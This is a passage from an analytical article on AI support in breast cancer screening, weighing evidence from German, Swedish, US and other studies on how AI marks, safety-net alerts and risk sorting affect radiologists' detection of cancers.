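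| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

An alert appeared in about one examination in 117, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Older CAD, by contrast, typically put two false marks on each four-image examination. The German radiologists therefore had much better reason to take an alert seriously, which may be why they accepted nearly half of the alerts.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise", which is probably too strong. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other could have spotted the cancer without it. Radiologists may also have read less carefully because they knew the software would alert them to an obvious mistake.

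The overall results are consistent with a substantial benefit. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it. After adjustment, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no significant change in recalls. The adjustment matters because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for the examinations tagged "normal" and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group.

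### Oversights or changed judgements

The safety net records the radiologist's decisions immediately before and after a mark appears, so it provides the most direct evidence from screening of what marks do. But it doesn't record why she first called the case normal. The log would show the same normal reading, alert and new decision whether she had made a search, recognition or decision error.

The eye-tracking experiment with 12 Dutch radiologists allows a rough estimate of the split. If the 204 German cancers divided as those radiologists' unaided misses did, about 26 would have been search errors, 61 recognition errors and 117 decision errors.

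The real share of decision errors was probably lower. A radiologist who overlooked a mass may accept the alert right away, while one who already examined it has a reason to stand by her decision. Masses that radiologists had already examined and dismissed would then be more common among the 1,156 alerts they rejected. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of those women had cancer, and plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

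The types of cancer are weak evidence that some were overlooked. Of the 204 cancers, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, compared with 19% of the other cancers in the AI group. This form often appears only as microcalcifications, which are easy to overlook. The evidence is weak because radiologists can also easily see microcalcifications and dismiss them.

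Reading times don't settle the question either. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations in the safety-net group and 30 seconds on those with neither a "normal" tag nor a high score, but a radiologist who had overlooked a cancer would still need time to examine it after the alert. Asking radiologists when the alert appears whether they had already noticed the marked place would give a better answer, though they can't always remember what they looked at.

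Programmes can also show late marks to a new reader, who has no earlier decision to defend. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which senior readers did an additional review of 1,345 examinations that the AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. That is only about one cancer for every 122 flagged examinations, partly because the AI flagged 12.4% of examinations, compared with 1.5% in Germany.

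### The Swedish trial

The German radiologists chose when to use AI, whereas Sweden's MASAI trial assigned women at random. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the analysis included 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI.

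An earlier version of Transpara scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious places, and AJMC reports that individual regions were scored from 1 to 98. Each examination score covers about a tenth of examinations, so radiologists probably saw no marks for about 70% of the women.

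The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse by this measure, but it did not show that AI-supported reading was better.

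Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of reading errors, because many of them were not visible at screening. Gommers's thesis reports that reviewers judge that about 14% to 35% of interval cancers were missed on the earlier mammogram. In the standard group, that would be 13 to 33 of the 93. Preventing all of these misses would have lowered the interval cancer rate by about a third at most.

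Sensitivity, here the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that radiologists found at screening, rose more clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. Most of the improvement came from these roughly 76 extra cancers, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, or never have caused symptoms.

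A greater willingness to recall women probably doesn't explain the extra cancers. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of the women in each group had a false alarm.

### One reader in the United States

In most US clinics, a single radiologist reads each examination. Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Medicine studied the effect of adopting Transpara for DBT in such a practice. According to Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*, they compared 21,630 examinations from 2022 and 2023 with 24,520 read with AI in 2024 and 2025. The recall rate went from 12.3% to 12.8% (p = 0.13), and the detection rate from 6.7 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women (p = 0.69).

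This result does not rule out a benefit from AI. The rates correspond to about 145 cancers before AI and 171 with it, so the true change in the detection rate could range from roughly a 17% fall to a 30% rise. That range includes both no benefit and the 17.6% increase in Germany. Practice may also have changed in other ways between the two periods.

The study shows that radiologists using AI can still find cancers it doesn't mark. The AI missed 15 of the 171 cancers they found, eight of them in examinations it rated low risk. The number of unmarked cancers the radiologists overlooked is unknown, because a detection rate includes only the cancers they found.

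Other US results are more favourable. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) describes a retrospective study of more than 100,000 DBT examinations in which AI was associated with higher detection. The benefit may depend on who reads the scans. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study in which an AI workflow raised general radiologists' detection rate to about that of breast specialists.

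### Why the gains don't belong to one type of error

In the Swedish trial, screening in the AI group differed in more than the marks on the mammograms. Most women in that group had one reader instead of two. According to Gommers, the trial gave the single-reading worklists only to experienced radiologists. Radiologists also knew each examination's score, which could have made them search for longer or recall a woman more readily even if they ignored the marks. The AI group required 44% less reading, so fatigue may have differed too.

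Any of these changes could have affected search, recognition or judgement, and nobody tracked the radiologists' eye movements. A trial could isolate the effect of marks by sorting examinations in the same way for both groups and showing marks in only one group.

Comparing programmes doesn't show the best time for marks to appear either. In Córdoba, Spain, radiologists saw the AI's findings as they read. In the Capital Region of Denmark, radiologists are instructed to consider the marks only after reading the examination themselves, and low-risk examinations have no decision support. Both programmes reported finding more cancers, as the German one did. But the Danish programme also moved many examinations from two readers to one, and relies on radiologists to follow the instructions.

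A much larger US trial began in October 2025 and aims to include 400,000 participants. According to BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, the first image on the screen in the AI group will be a one-page report showing the examination's overall risk. The trial will compare AI information shown at the start with no AI, so it won't test whether showing the same information later would work better.

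### Sorting changes how common cancer is

In a 2025 editorial, Wolfe thought AI might be more useful for sorting examinations than for marking them. The editorial, titled *Behavioral Research Will Help Us Understand When AI Will Help Radiologists* according to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, discusses the Dutch eye-tracking experiment. In remarks that AuntMinnie quotes, he notes that the AI in that experiment could have labelled half of the normal mammograms as normal without mislabelling any of the cancers.

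Sorting also changes the prevalence of cancer among the remaining examinations. In the example Hall quotes, removing half of the examinations raises prevalence from 0.4% to only 0.8%. Wolfe wondered whether radiologists would behave as if cancer were much more common than that. If they did, they might search longer and recall more women, and so make fewer errors of every type without any help from marks.

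The Johns Hopkins figures show how much the effect on cancer prevalence depends on the risk cutoff. Cancer was present in 7 of every 1,000 examinations overall. Removing the low-risk examinations would have raised this to about 17 per 1,000. A separate list of only the elevated-risk examinations would have contained 98 cancers per 1,000, close to the 10% prevalence in some of the laboratory experiments with students.

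Sorting examinations with AI sharply lowers the prevalence of cancer among those tagged "normal". In Germany, radiologists found cancer in only 45 of the 262,055 examinations with this tag, or about one in 5,800. The software let them read these examinations one after another, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on each. People are most likely to stop searching early and to doubt what they see under these conditions.

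Radiologists may have missed more cancers in examinations the software tagged "normal" when they could see the tag. In the group without AI support, where the tag was hidden, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 of these examinations. At that rate, they would have found about 36 among the AI group's 154,891, but they found 20. The shortfall of 16 is close to what chance could produce, and the radiologists' choice of software may have distorted it. They also recalled a slightly larger share of these women in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't suggest a general reluctance to question the tag.

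Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall, it would be small compared with the 204 cancers diagnosed after safety-net alerts, unless radiologists would have found most of those anyway. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI and recalls 15% lower. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those examinations would have been missed at that screening.
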